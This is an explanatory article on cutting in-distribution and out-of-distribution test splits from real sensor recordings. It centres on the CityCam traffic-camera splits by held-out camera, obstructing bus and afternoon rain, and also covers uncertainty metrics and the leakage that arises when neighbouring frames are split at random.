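# Building in-distribution and out-of-distribution test splits from real sensor recordings by holding out cameras, rare events or weather periods

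## What are in-distribution and out-of-distribution splits, and why cut them from real recordings?

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. The split is the rule that assigns each recording to a part. Under a random split, the test recordings come from the same sources and conditions as the training recordings, so they are in-distribution (ID). A designer can also withhold a whole source or condition from training, such as one camera or every rainy afternoon, and keep it for the test. These withheld recordings are out-of-distribution (OOD), and testing on them simulates deploying the model somewhere new.

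Suppose a city's engineers train a neural network to count vehicles, using images from five street cameras labelled with human counts, and then apply it to a sixth camera. Each camera produces a sensor stream, a time-ordered sequence of recordings from one device. The sixth stream shows a different road from a different height, perhaps with a row of parked cars that the other five lack. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (De Mathelin, Deheeger et al., 2023) sets up this counting task on CityCam, a collection of images from city traffic cameras.

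The engineers need at least four sets of images. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The ID test set holds fresh images from the same five cameras, and the OOD test set holds images from cameras not used in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, includes five sets of photographs from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The training images came from 243 traps and the OOD test images from 48 others. The ID validation and ID test images came from the training traps on different days. Another 32 traps supplied an OOD validation set, so that developers could tune a model for unfamiliar cameras without using the ones in the final test. Images from one burst always went into the same set. Recordings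 that share a source and are kept in the same set form a group. Grouping helps prevent leakage, where the training set contains a near-copy of a test image.

Having both test sets shows how much worse a model does at new sites. A standard image classifier in that benchmark had a macro F1 score, which runs to 100 and gives rare species the same weight as common ones, of 47.0 on the ID test and 31.0 on the OOD test. This 16-point difference is the generalisation gap. Someone who saw only the ID score would expect too much of the model at a new site, while the OOD score alone would not show whether the new sites caused the errors or the species were hard to recognise anywhere. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the choice of score. In plain accuracy, the same classifier fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%.

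Reporting both scores also helps in judging a new method. Models that do better on ID data often do better on OOD data too, so a higher OOD score may reflect a better model overall rather than one that the shift affects less. Koh and colleagues ask developers to publish both for this reason. They also warn that the gap compares performance on different images, and one set may be harder. In their example of detecting wheat heads in field photographs, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and a model would do worse there even if its training images had come from the same region. They accept the comparison for the camera traps because they assigned many traps to the sets at random. They chose their datasets for having large gaps, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is for real shifts in general.

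### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model later receives. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives precise definitions of two special cases. Here, x is the input (an image), y is the correct answer (the number of vehicles), p denotes probabilities in the training data, and q denotes probabilities in the later data.

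Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the correct answer for a given input stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). At dusk the road looks dark and shiny, but an image with seven vehicles still has seven. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, q(y) ≠ p(y), but the distribution of inputs for a given answer stays the same, q(x | y) = p(x | y). If a nearby road closure sends extra traffic past the camera, images with fifteen vehicles become common, but each looks like the fifteen-vehicle images in the training set.

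Extra traffic also changes the overall mix of images, so q(x) differs from p(x) under label shift as well. The cases differ in which conditional probability stays the same. Under label shift, the best guess for an ambiguous image can change. For example, on a busier road, a dark smear in the distance is more likely to be two cars than one.

Real recordings rarely fit either definition. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions in the field, partly because they make computation easier, but critics have found each insufficient on its own. A new camera trap changes the light, vegetation and viewing angle, and also the mix of animals. A new traffic camera may well also overlook a busier road.

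Classification adds another possibility, semantic shift, where the new data contain classes that were absent from training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, reserve "OOD" for new classes and count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is still the right answer. But De Mathelin and colleagues treat images from an unfamiliar camera as OOD even though the task is the same. The second usage is the practical one for splits of sensor recordings, where data are OOD if the designer deliberately kept their camera, event or condition out of training.

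### Three ways to obtain shifted data

The easiest way to make an out-of-distribution test set is to use a program to add noise, blur, fog or snow to ordinary test images at a chosen strength. The original labels usually still apply. This gives excellent control, because the same scene exists with and without the fog and nothing else differs. However, simulated fog may not behave like real fog.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested whether performance on artificially corrupted driving scenes predicts performance in real night, fog, rain and snow. It compared many models that label every pixel of a street image, all trained on the same dataset. Each was scored on 15 artificial corruptions and on photographs taken in the real conditions. Models that did well on the artificial set tended to do well on the real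 one, with a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow alone, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did.

They conclude that corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models. That seems fair for the average but less so for any one kind of weather, and a correlation across models shows how they rank, not how much performance they would lose in real fog. Part of the agreement may also arise because better models tend to do well under all conditions. By contrast, an earlier study of image classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. Some changes are also hard to add to an image artificially,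 and *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an object's shape and 3D pose.

Another way is to take the OOD data from a different dataset. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the common practice for testing OOD detection, the task of deciding whether an input is ID or OOD. One dataset serves as ID, for instance CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten classes such as airplanes and dogs. Datasets with no classes in common serve as OOD, for instance handwritten digits or textures. Such data are plentiful, and there is little doubt that they are OOD once someone has removed any images that show ID classes (1,305 images in one collection of scenes).

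But nearly everything differs between a photograph of a dog and a handwritten digit, so a detector can succeed by using superficial differences in style. Yang and colleagues report this criticism of early benchmarks, and note that scores on some had passed 99%, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. The test also can't show whether the classifier labels unfamiliar images correctly, only whether a detector flags them, because none of the ten classes is the right answer for a digit. A second dataset with the same task and labels avoids this problem, but Zhao and colleagues still call the result "a very coarse measure of robustness", because it combines changes of texture, shape and context in one number.

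Holding out part of a real recording keeps the task, the labels and usually the equipment the same. The shift is one that actually happened, such as water drops on a lens, so nobody had to choose its strength. Because the held-out images still have correct answers, the designer can measure both accuracy and out-of-distribution detection. However, the designer can't change one factor at a time. Traffic and daylight may change along with the rain, and a second camera differs from the first in many ways. The designer is also limited to what the cameras recorded, which may be very little if the event is rare.

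This loss of control affects most test sets of real images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) notes that ImageNet-R, a collection for testing changes of style, also contains heavy changes of shape and perspective. It instead generates images in which the shift grows gradually while the layout of the picture varies less. Zhao and colleagues used real photographs. They searched the internet for objects with one unusual property, such as a strange texture or bad weather, and threw out images in which several things were unusual. They kept 2,632 images, and annotation took more than 650 hours. This allowed them to measure the factors separately, and one standard classifier lost 16.0 percentage points in unfamiliar weather and 6.5 in unfamiliar surroundings. A designer who only divides up existing recordings usually cannot separate the factors in this way.

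So a holdout is the most realistic of these tests and the hardest to interpret. It comes in three main designs:

- **Camera holdout:** the model trains on some cameras and the test uses others.
- **Rare-event holdout:** the designer removes every recording of an unusual event, such as a bus that blocks the view, and keeps those recordings for the test.
- **Weather or time holdout:** the model trains on one stretch of weather or one part of the day and the test uses another.

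### How the scores work

Accuracy, or the average error in a count, shows how often or how far a model is wrong. It ignores whether the model gave any warning. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes both into account by penalising predictions that are wrong and confident, and lower is better. In a classifier it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For vehicle counts, de Mathelin and colleagues have the network output an expected count μ and a standard deviation σ, its own estimate of how far off it may be. If the true count is y, the NLL for that image is, apart from a constant,

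½ (log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²).

Suppose the true count is 12 and the network predicts 8. The score is 8.0 with σ = 1 and about 1.9 with σ = 4, because the wider margin reduces the penalty for the error. But if the network predicts exactly 12, the wider margin worsens the score from 0 to about 1.4.

A good NLL on ID data does not guarantee sensible uncertainty elsewhere. De Mathelin and colleagues compare four methods on simple artificial problems. The methods give nearly the same uncertainties where there were training data but very different ones where there were none, so one could not have distinguished them using an ID validation set.

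OOD detection needs other measures. The model gives every image an uncertainty score, and a useful score is higher for OOD images than for ID ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID image. For example, if three ID images score 1, 3 and 6 and two OOD images score 4 and 9, there are six pairs to compare. The OOD image with score 9 is above all three ID images, and the one with score 4 is above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A tied pair counts as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a result below 50% means the model tends to be more certain on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones.

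AUROC needs no threshold, but an alarm in a control room does. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%. Lower is better, and a score that carries no information gets about 95%. Published work disagrees, however, on which class is "positive":

- **ID as positive:** the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that slip through with them.
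- **OOD as positive:** the threshold catches 95% of OOD images, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images that set off a false alarm.

The two conventions can give different results on identical scores. With only five images in the example above, reaching 95% of either class requires including every image in it. Accepting every ID image means accepting scores up to 6, which also accepts one of the two OOD images, or 50%. Catching every OOD image means flagging scores of 4 and above, which also flags one of the three ID images, or 33%. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score's direction is reversed along with the classes.

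Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but differ, without saying so, on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. The convention still varies. Yang and colleagues count ID as positive in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive in its successor. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, names OOD as the positive class but sets the threshold at 95% of the ID data. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets its threshold on the anomalies. De Mathelin and colleagues cite the first OpenOOD paper for their CityCam results, which suggests that their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images mistaken for ID.

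## How were three such splits cut from one set of traffic cameras?

The CityCam images come from 212 traffic webcams at important junctions in New York. Zhang, Wu and colleagues collected them to measure how crowded the roads were with cameras the city already had, and described them in 2017 under the name WebCamT in *Understanding Traffic Density from Large-Scale Web Camera Data*. The images have a low resolution of 352 by 240 pixels, and a car at the far end of the road may cover only 5 by 5 pixels. The cameras record about one frame per second, so a car can travel a long way between frames, and some cars appear in only one.

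For four weeks the team downloaded four hours of video a day from each camera: 7 to 8 am, noon to 1 pm, 3 to 4 pm and 6 to 7 pm. They labelled 60,000 of the roughly 60 million frames. They drew a box around each vehicle and recorded its direction and which of ten types it was, such as taxi, van, big truck or big bus. They also counted the vehicles in a chosen stretch of road and recorded the weather as sunny, cloudy, rainy, snowy or intensely sunny.

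Zhang and colleagues made their own split, with 42,200 frames for training and 17,800 for testing. The test frames came from 61 videos at eight cameras, filmed at different times from the training videos. They do not mention keeping any camera out of training, so the test probably covered new times at cameras the model had already seen. Their best model, a neural network, was off by 2.74 vehicles on average downtown and by 2.52 on parkways. They took this as evidence that the model generalises, since the test videos covered a range of weather, traffic and viewpoints. But if the cameras were the same, the result is little evidence of how the model would perform at a junction missing from training. They named transfer between cameras as a topic for future research.

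### Three ways to divide the images

De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues cut three new splits from these images for *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023). Most earlier tests of OOD uncertainty involved classifiers. The few for models that predict a number included one that separated male from female faces in an age-prediction dataset. The team wanted shifts that happen in practice and are visible in the images. They reused the three splits in their later paper on weight entropy.

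Camera-Shift uses ten cameras. For each run, the researchers draw five at random for training and treat the other five as OOD, with about 20,000 images in each group. Because they redraw for every run, the result depends less on one unusual street than with a fixed choice.

BigBus-Shift uses the five cameras that have some images marked "big-bus", a label the researchers use when a large vehicle hides a significant part of the view. About 1,000 marked images form the OOD set, and about 17,000 others form the ID set. Both sets show the same five streets, so only the obstruction is new.

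Weather-Shift uses images from cameras 164, 166 and 572 on 23 February, when the weather changed a lot between 9 am and 6 pm. Images from before 2 pm are ID and later ones are OOD, with about 2,500 in each set. Rain began at around 4 pm, and drops on the lens of camera 164 gradually blurred its pictures.

De Mathelin and colleagues regard the hidden views and the rain as anomalies. Even people find it hard to count the vehicles in such images, so a good model's uncertainty should be high. But images from a new camera may be perfectly clear, and a user might expect correct counts from them rather than high uncertainty.

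### The counting model

The model has two parts. The larger part is ResNet50, an image network already trained to classify ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. It turns each street image into a list of numbers, called features, and is not trained further. A small network then learns to count from these features. It has three layers of 100 neurons and outputs the expected count μ and the standard deviation σ. Its loss is the NLL from the previous section.

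This set-up takes little compute, so it is practical to compare many methods, but the results are limited to small networks on fixed features. A network that learned its features from street images might respond differently to a new street or a wet lens.

The standard method in the comparison is a deep ensemble of five such networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. Its uncertainty score for an image is

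u = (average of the five σ²) + (variance of the five μ).

Suppose every network gives σ = 1. If the five counts are 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, their variance is 0.4 and u is 1.4. If they are 2, 6, 8, 10 and 14, the average is still 8, but the variance is 16 and u is 17. Because the warning comes from disagreement between the networks, u stays low if all five make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image, and the ensemble gives a wrong count with low uncertainty.

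This happens often, because separately trained networks tend to arrive at similar solutions. MaxWEnt's tutorial *2D Classification Example* demonstrates it with two classes of points on a plane. Five networks trained on the same points agree over much of the surrounding area, where none of them had any data. De Mathelin and colleagues attribute this to two training habits. Developers usually penalise large weights, which rules out many networks that would fit the training data equally well. They also choose their settings by the loss on ID validation data, which does not favour networks that disagree elsewhere.

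### DARE and MaxWEnt

Both of the team's methods try to produce networks that agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible everywhere else.

Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) reward large weights instead of penalising them, but only while the network still fits the training images. For a network with weights θ₁ to θ_d, training minimises

L − λ · (1/d) Σ log θ_k²,

where L is the loss on the training data. The switch λ is 1 while L is at or below a threshold and 0 while it is above. The weights therefore grow until the fit suffers, and growth then pauses until the fit recovers. On CityCam, de Mathelin and colleagues set the threshold at 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary deep ensemble. The weights with most room to grow are those attached to neurons that the training images barely activate, since changing them hardly affects the loss. If an unfamiliar image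 activates one of these neurons, the large weights amplify its signal. They also differ between the five networks, so the predictions spread out.

Maximum Weight Entropy (MaxWEnt) starts from a network that has finished training and adds random noise to its weights. A weight with trained value w_k becomes w_k + φ_k z_k, where z_k is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and φ_k sets the amount of noise. The method keeps w_k fixed and adjusts φ_k to minimise

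(average training loss under the noise) − λ Σ log φ_k².

λ is a fixed number that the user chooses. The sum measures the entropy of the weights, or how widely they are spread, so the method adds as much noise as it can without making the fit much worse. Each draw of the noise gives a slightly different network, and the researchers compare the predictions of 50 such networks.

A linear model with squared error shows why this helps. The best choice there is φ_k² = λ / a_k², where a_k² is the average squared value of feature k in the training data. If λ = 0.04 and a feature is nearly always close to zero in training, with a_k² = 0.01, then φ_k² = 4. This feature adds 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 to the variance of the predictions on a typical training image, but 2² × 4 = 16 on an unfamiliar image where the feature equals 2.

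The stronger variant, MaxWEnt-SVD, also accounts for combinations of neurons. It finds them with singular value decomposition, a standard way to identify the directions in which data vary most and least. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together on the training images. Both are active, so the basic method cannot add much noise to the weights of either. But their difference is always near zero, so MaxWEnt-SVD can add a lot of noise in that direction. An image that activates only one of the two then gets widely scattered predictions.

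The noise makes the counts less accurate, so the researchers recommend two passes. The first uses the full noise to decide whether an image is OOD. If it is not, the second uses reduced noise to count the vehicles.

### How large was the drop, and did the models give warning?

The DARE experiments measured NLL, averaged over five runs (lower is better):

| Split | Deep ensemble, ID | Deep ensemble, OOD | DARE, ID | DARE, OOD |
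|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-Shift | 1.03 | 6.04 | 1.18 | 3.64 |
| BigBus-Shift | 0.89 | 3.66 | 1.06 | 2.99 |
| Weather-Shift | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.27 | 2.33 |

The deep ensemble performed worse under all three shifts, with the largest drop on new cameras. NLL combines the size of the errors with the width of the margins, and neither paper gives the average error in vehicles for these splits. Readers therefore cannot tell how much worse the counts became, such as whether the model miscounts by two cars or by ten at a new junction.

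DARE improved the OOD score a good deal on new cameras and somewhat on hidden views, and its ID score became only slightly worse. Even so, its NLL on new cameras was about three times its NLL on familiar ones. In the rain it did no better than the deep ensemble, since the difference of 0.08 is smaller than the variation between runs. However, its calibration error in the rain, which measures how far the stated margins are from the actual errors, fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

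The MaxWEnt experiments asked instead whether the uncertainty score separates OOD images from ID ones. These are new runs, three per split, so the networks are not the ones that produced the NLL figures. The MaxWEnt-SVD results in the table are for an ensemble of five networks, the best variant:

| Split | Deep ensemble, AUROC | MaxWEnt-SVD, AUROC | Deep ensemble, FPR@95 | MaxWEnt-SVD, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
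| Camera-Shift | 52.1 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 15.3 |
| BigBus-Shift | 77.9 | 88.6 | 82.0 | 53.5 |
| Weather-Shift | 77.5 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 59.8 |

The deep ensemble's NLL was worst on new cameras, where its uncertainty scores were also least useful, barely better than guessing. A designer who had tested only hidden views and rain would have concluded that the scores usually show when something is wrong.

Every method except the two versions of MaxWEnt-SVD also failed on new cameras, with AUROCs between 43.5 and 58.5. With five networks, switching from basic MaxWEnt to the SVD variant raised the AUROC from 58.5 to 96.9. A plausible explanation is that a new street produces familiar features in unfamiliar combinations, which only the SVD variant is designed to detect. The same switch added only 8.1 and 5.9 points on the other two splits.

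De Mathelin and colleagues probably count in-distribution images as positive. If so, a threshold that accepts 95% of images from familiar cameras also accepts 15.3% of images from new ones. Under the opposite convention, 15.3% would be the rate of false alarms on familiar cameras. The difference matters to an operator because missed shifts and false alarms have different consequences. Under either convention, the best method's error rate is above 50% for hidden views and rain, which is too high for a useful alarm.

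The results are also somewhat uncertain because there were few runs. The standard deviation of MaxWEnt-SVD's FPR@95 in the rain was 7.6 points over three runs. For the single-network version of basic MaxWEnt, the published standard deviation is 0.0 on every split, even Camera-Shift, where each run should use different cameras. This suggests that these figures come from one run.

### The choice of settings

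MaxWEnt-SVD's success depends heavily on λ. The researchers tried five values on Camera-Shift and got these AUROCs:

| λ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 53 | 76 | 90 | 97 | 61 |

The main results use λ = 10 throughout. The usual practice of choosing the value with the lowest ID validation loss would have led to λ = 1000 and a score of 61. That value also had the lowest validation loss on the other two splits, but it did not give the best detection on either.

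De Mathelin and colleagues recommend choosing the λ with the highest weight entropy among those that keep the validation loss below a limit. This rule needs no OOD data, and it picks λ = 100, the best value, on all three splits. But entropy predicts detection less reliably than they suggest. On every split, λ = 1000 gave higher entropy than λ = 10 but worse detection.

The CityCam splits have only an ID side and an OOD side, so the researchers studied λ on the same kinds of OOD images they used to compare methods. A separate OOD validation set, like the one in the WILDS camera-trap split, would help. Camera-Shift could easily provide one, for instance by using five cameras for training, two for choosing settings and three for the final test.

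Neither paper describes how the researchers separated the ID test images from the training images on CityCam. In the MaxWEnt paper's experiments on tables of numbers, they drew 10% of the ID data at random. If they did the same with the street images, many test images had close neighbours in the training set, filmed seconds earlier (see the next section). This would inflate the ID scores and the gap between ID and OOD.

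### What does the camera split mix together?

Cameras differ in traffic as well as background. Zhang and colleagues found that downtown cameras show denser traffic on average than parkway cameras, and they divided their own training data into these two groups. If the ten cameras of Camera-Shift include both kinds, a random draw could put mostly downtown streets in training and mostly parkways in the test, or the reverse, which would make the shift larger in some runs than in others. De Mathelin and colleagues do not describe the ten streets, so it is unclear how much this matters.

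The high AUROC on this split does not show that the detector can identify which of its counts are wrong, because it can score well just by recognising that the street is new. Testing this would require comparing uncertainty with error for each image from the new cameras, whereas AUROC here only measures how well the detector separates ID from OOD images.

### Why is the weather split blurred in more than one sense?

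The cut at 2 pm comes about two hours before the rain, so images from 2 to 4 pm are labelled OOD even though nothing very unusual happens in them. De Mathelin and colleagues plotted the predictions over the afternoon, and between 2:00 and 2:30 pm both the deep ensemble and MaxWEnt gave narrow margins that contained the true count. A user would want such margins, but they lower a method's AUROC, which is higher when images taken after 2 pm get higher uncertainty.

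If the afternoon images are spread evenly over the four hours, half of them come from before the rain. AUROC is an average over the OOD images, so an ideal rain detector would score 100% on the rainy half and 50% on the ordinary half, or 75% overall. The deep ensemble and MaxWEnt-SVD both scored higher, at 77.5% and 86.7%. If the assumption of an even spread is about right, these methods must also have detected something else different about the early afternoon, such as the light or the amount of traffic.

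The plot of the afternoon supports this suspicion for the deep ensemble. Its margins did not widen as the rain got worse, and at around 5:30 pm, when the blur had become critical for counting, they even seemed narrower than they had been before 2:30 pm. The ensemble's score of 77.5 therefore probably owes little to the most blurred images. MaxWEnt's margins did grow, starting after 5 pm, but this could reflect the approach of evening as well as the blur. Sunset in New York on that date is at about 5:40 pm, so the light was fading as the drops accumulated. Traffic was probably changing too, since Zhang and colleagues found it generally heaviest between 6 and 7 pm.

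Few of the images are heavily blurred, because the blur affected mainly camera 164, one of the three. If the images are also spread evenly over the cameras, only about a sixth of the OOD set, or some 400 images, comes from that camera after 4 pm. The average score for the whole afternoon is therefore a poor measure of how well a model performs with water on the lens.

The ordinary images distort the NLL in the opposite direction, making the rain look less harmful than it was. The deep ensemble's NLL was 1.25 in the morning and 2.25 in the afternoon. If the half of the afternoon before the rain had scored like the morning, the rainy half would have averaged 3.25. The small gap on this split may therefore reflect where the researchers cut the day more than how well the model handles rain.

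The labels are also unreliable in the heaviest rain, when De Mathelin and colleagues note that the human annotator could no longer count the vehicles accurately. If the annotator misses cars hidden behind water drops, the recorded count is too low, and a model that misses the same cars scores better than one that counts correctly. These label errors affect the NLL but not the AUROC, which uses the division into ID and OOD rather than the vehicle counts, while the early cut at 2 pm affects both.

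A designer could fix much of this with the same recordings. The images from 2 to 4 pm could form a third set, to check how much the scores change over the day without rain. The images after 4 pm would be the OOD set, with scores reported separately for each camera and the images the annotator could not count left out. The weather label in the original dataset could help place the cut, although a "rainy" label does not show whether the lens was wet.

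### What exactly is a "big bus"?

De Mathelin and colleagues refer to the 2017 paper for the meaning of the "big-bus" mark, but in that paper "big bus" is one of the ten vehicle types that annotators could assign to a box. Zhang and colleagues describe no mark for an image whose view is hidden. De Mathelin and colleagues also changed their description of the split slightly, writing first that a bus hides part of the image and then, in the MaxWEnt paper, that a large vehicle does.

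There are two likely explanations. The files that Zhang's team released may include an extra mark for images with a hidden view that is not described in their paper. This would fit with only some cameras having marked images, since ordinary buses would probably appear on most downtown streets. Or the split may use the vehicle type, and "hidden view" may be an interpretation of that type.

If the label records only vehicle type, some OOD images may show a bus far down the road that hides almost nothing, while images of a big truck close to the camera stay in the training set. Such errors in both the ID and OOD sets would lower the AUROC of even a good detector, so the score of 88.6 might partly reflect noisy labels. Anyone using this split should check a sample of ID and OOD images before drawing conclusions.

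This event is worth testing, whatever the exact rule. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that large buses and trucks close to the camera sometimes caused large errors when their model summed vehicle density across the image, and they changed their network partly to correct for this. But the correct count is itself uncertain when a bus hides the road. The annotators could draw boxes only around vehicles they could see, so a count of three may mean three vehicles in total, or three visible vehicles and several more behind the bus. A slow bus can also fill many frames in a row, so the 1,000 images may show far fewer than 1,000 separate events.

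### Recordings outside the published hours

The recording times do not match either. On the 2017 schedule, the only full hours of video between 9 am and 6 pm would be noon to 1 pm and 3 to 4 pm, and there would be no video from 2:00 to 2:30 pm or from 4 to 6 pm. But de Mathelin and colleagues show predictions for these periods, so their images must include some recorded outside the schedule, unless the time stamps are wrong.

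None of the three papers explains this. The New York team most likely recorded more than the schedule in their paper covers. The paper describes four weeks of collection, but to show that the model can detect unusual traffic, Zhang and colleagues compared Independence Day with 29 April and 2 May, dates that span more than nine weeks.

Weather-Shift has about 5,000 images, whereas three cameras running for nine hours at one frame per second would produce about 97,000. If the images were spread evenly, there would be one from each camera about every 19 seconds. But Zhang and colleagues also matched the same car across successive frames, which requires labelled frames close together in time. The images may therefore come in short clips with long gaps between them, and some hours may have many more images than others. If so, the estimate that half of the OOD images come from before the rain could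 be well off. The time stamps in the image files would show how the images are spaced and how many were taken before the rain. A new version of the split should publish the number of images per camera and hour.

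## Why can the frames of a stream not be treated as independent samples?

Neighbouring frames from a fixed camera show the same road, and often the same vehicles, a second apart. If a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the model is tested on an image much like one it was trained on.

Suppose seven cars wait at a red light for 30 seconds while the camera records one frame per second. A researcher labels each frame with the count 7 and later moves a random 10% of the whole recording into the ID test set. About three of the 30 frames go to the test set, and the other 27 stay in training. About 99% of test frames have a training frame from one second earlier or later, because the chance that both neighboring frames also went to the test set is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With 30% of the frames in the test set, the share is still 91%.

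The network can reduce its training error by learning to recognise vehicles or by memorising that this particular picture goes with the answer 7. Either way it gets the three test frames right, but only recognising vehicles will help at another junction, or at the same junction an hour later. A good score on a random split is therefore weak evidence that the model can count.

Designers can measure this kind of leakage before they train anything. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, reduces each image to a 64-bit code, so that similar images get similar codes. It groups images whose codes differ from a central image's code by at most 6 bits. The leakage rate is the share of test images with a training image in the same group. It was 75% for a random split and, by construction, 0 when each group was kept on one side of the split.

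Removing near-copies is not always enough, because the background also shows which camera took the picture. If one street has twelve vehicles on average and another has three, a network can recognise the street and guess its average. This helps if the model will be used with the same cameras, but not with a new one.

Leakage can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* with 48 simulated machine bearings, half of them faulty. Three features indicate the fault and average 1.5 in faulty bearings. Another 48 features, one per bearing, only identify the bearing, but their signal is much stronger, at 8. All features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule that ignores the bearing's identity averages the three fault features and compares the result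 with 0.75. The noise in this average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from either group's average, and the rule is right 90.3% of the time.

A logistic regression, which can give every feature its own weight, beat this limit on new samples from the training bearings. It could only do so by memorising which bearings were faulty. A small decision tree, which has too few branches to memorise many bearings, did worse on that test but better on unseen bearings once the training set had at least four.

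### Random and per-camera splits of the same traffic images

In *Unsupervised Vehicle Counting via Multiple Camera Domain Adaptation*, Ciampi, Santiago and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of split on about 42,000 CityCam images from ten cameras. Their network counts vehicles by estimating their density in each part of the image and adding up the densities. They trained it once after randomly splitting images from all ten cameras into training and validation sets, and once using seven cameras for training and the other three for validation.

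The errors were clearly larger on the three unseen cameras by all three measures: the average error in the vehicle count, the average squared error, and the error relative to the true count. The paper calls this a "remarkable loss in performance", given that all the cameras are in the same city and recorded under similar conditions. It shows the errors only as curves over the course of training, without giving the numbers.

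In a later thesis, *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting*, Ciampi (2022) trained a different network on about 25,000 images from seven cameras and tested it on three others. Its counts were off by 3.24 vehicles on average, with an average relative error of 21%. A variant that also trained on unlabelled images from the new cameras was off by 2.86 vehicles, or 19%. These errors may be slightly too low, because Ciampi used labelled images from the same three cameras to decide which version of the network to keep. The thesis has no random split for comparison. Zhang and colleagues' lower errors came from another network and other images, so subtracting them from 3.24 would not show how much error a new camera adds.

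The 2020 comparison also changes several things at once. Under the random split, the test frames have close neighbours in the training set, every test street also appears in training, and the training set covers ten streets instead of seven. More varied training data usually helps, but not always. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) used eight cameras from the same dataset and found that adding a very different camera to the training set could make counts at the target camera less accurate.

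Vieira and colleagues avoid this problem by training one model and changing only the test set. A designer could do the same with the traffic images by training on seven cameras and holding out three kinds of test images: random frames from the training hours, whole hours from the same seven cameras, and all the images from the remaining three cameras. The difference in scores between random frames and whole hours would show how much the near-copies raise the score, and the difference between whole hours and new cameras would show how much an unfamiliar street lowers it.

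### How large is the effect with other sensors?

A split can prevent leakage for one task and allow it for another. The nuScenes driving dataset contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and its original split never divides a drive between sets. This works well for detecting other vehicles, which will have moved by the next time the car comes past. But researchers also use the dataset for online mapping, where a model predicts the lane lines and road edges around the car from its sensors. For this task, training drives can leak test answers when they cover the same streets, because the correct map of a street is the same on every visit.

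*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that the car had recorded about 79% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples within 5 metres of a training sample. A new split by place, within the same cities, reduced this to about 1%. The mapping method MapTRv2 had a mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted lines match the real ones, of 72.7 out of 100 on the original split and 26.2 when trained and tested on separate places. Testing in different cities or districts lowered the score only a little further, to about 21, so most of the drop occurred even on unfamiliar streets in familiar cities.

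The predictions also seem to come from memorization. An older version of the method, trained on the original split, correctly drew a lane line behind trucks and barriers, and a road edge that was not visible in any of the images.

In another driving dataset, Argoverse 2, about 42% to 45% of the evaluation samples were close to a training sample, and MapTRv2 fell only from 65.3 to 55.2. Less overlap may explain the smaller drop, but Argoverse 2 also covers more than three times the area, which probably helps a model on new streets. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same on both datasets, but some conclusions about design changed. For example, also training the model to estimate depth had seemed to help on nuScenes, but the benefit nearly vanished when the test places were separate from the training places.

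Engineers in factories use vibration sensors to detect damaged bearings. They usually cut a long recording into short windows, and many then split the windows at random between training and test sets. Even windows that don't overlap in time come from the same bearing in the same machine. Splitting by load or speed also puts the same bearing in both sets, so the model can memorise which bearing has which fault. Vieira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the test used different bearings. Part of that drop could come from training on fewer bearings, so Vieira and colleagues keep the model fixed in their own experiments.

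Contrary to the other evidence, the team that published one of the standard bearing datasets reported 98.3% accuracy when training and testing on different bearings, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They also checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight used random splits, nine split the data by operating condition and one did not describe its split. None kept the training and test bearings separate, and most reported accuracies above 98%.

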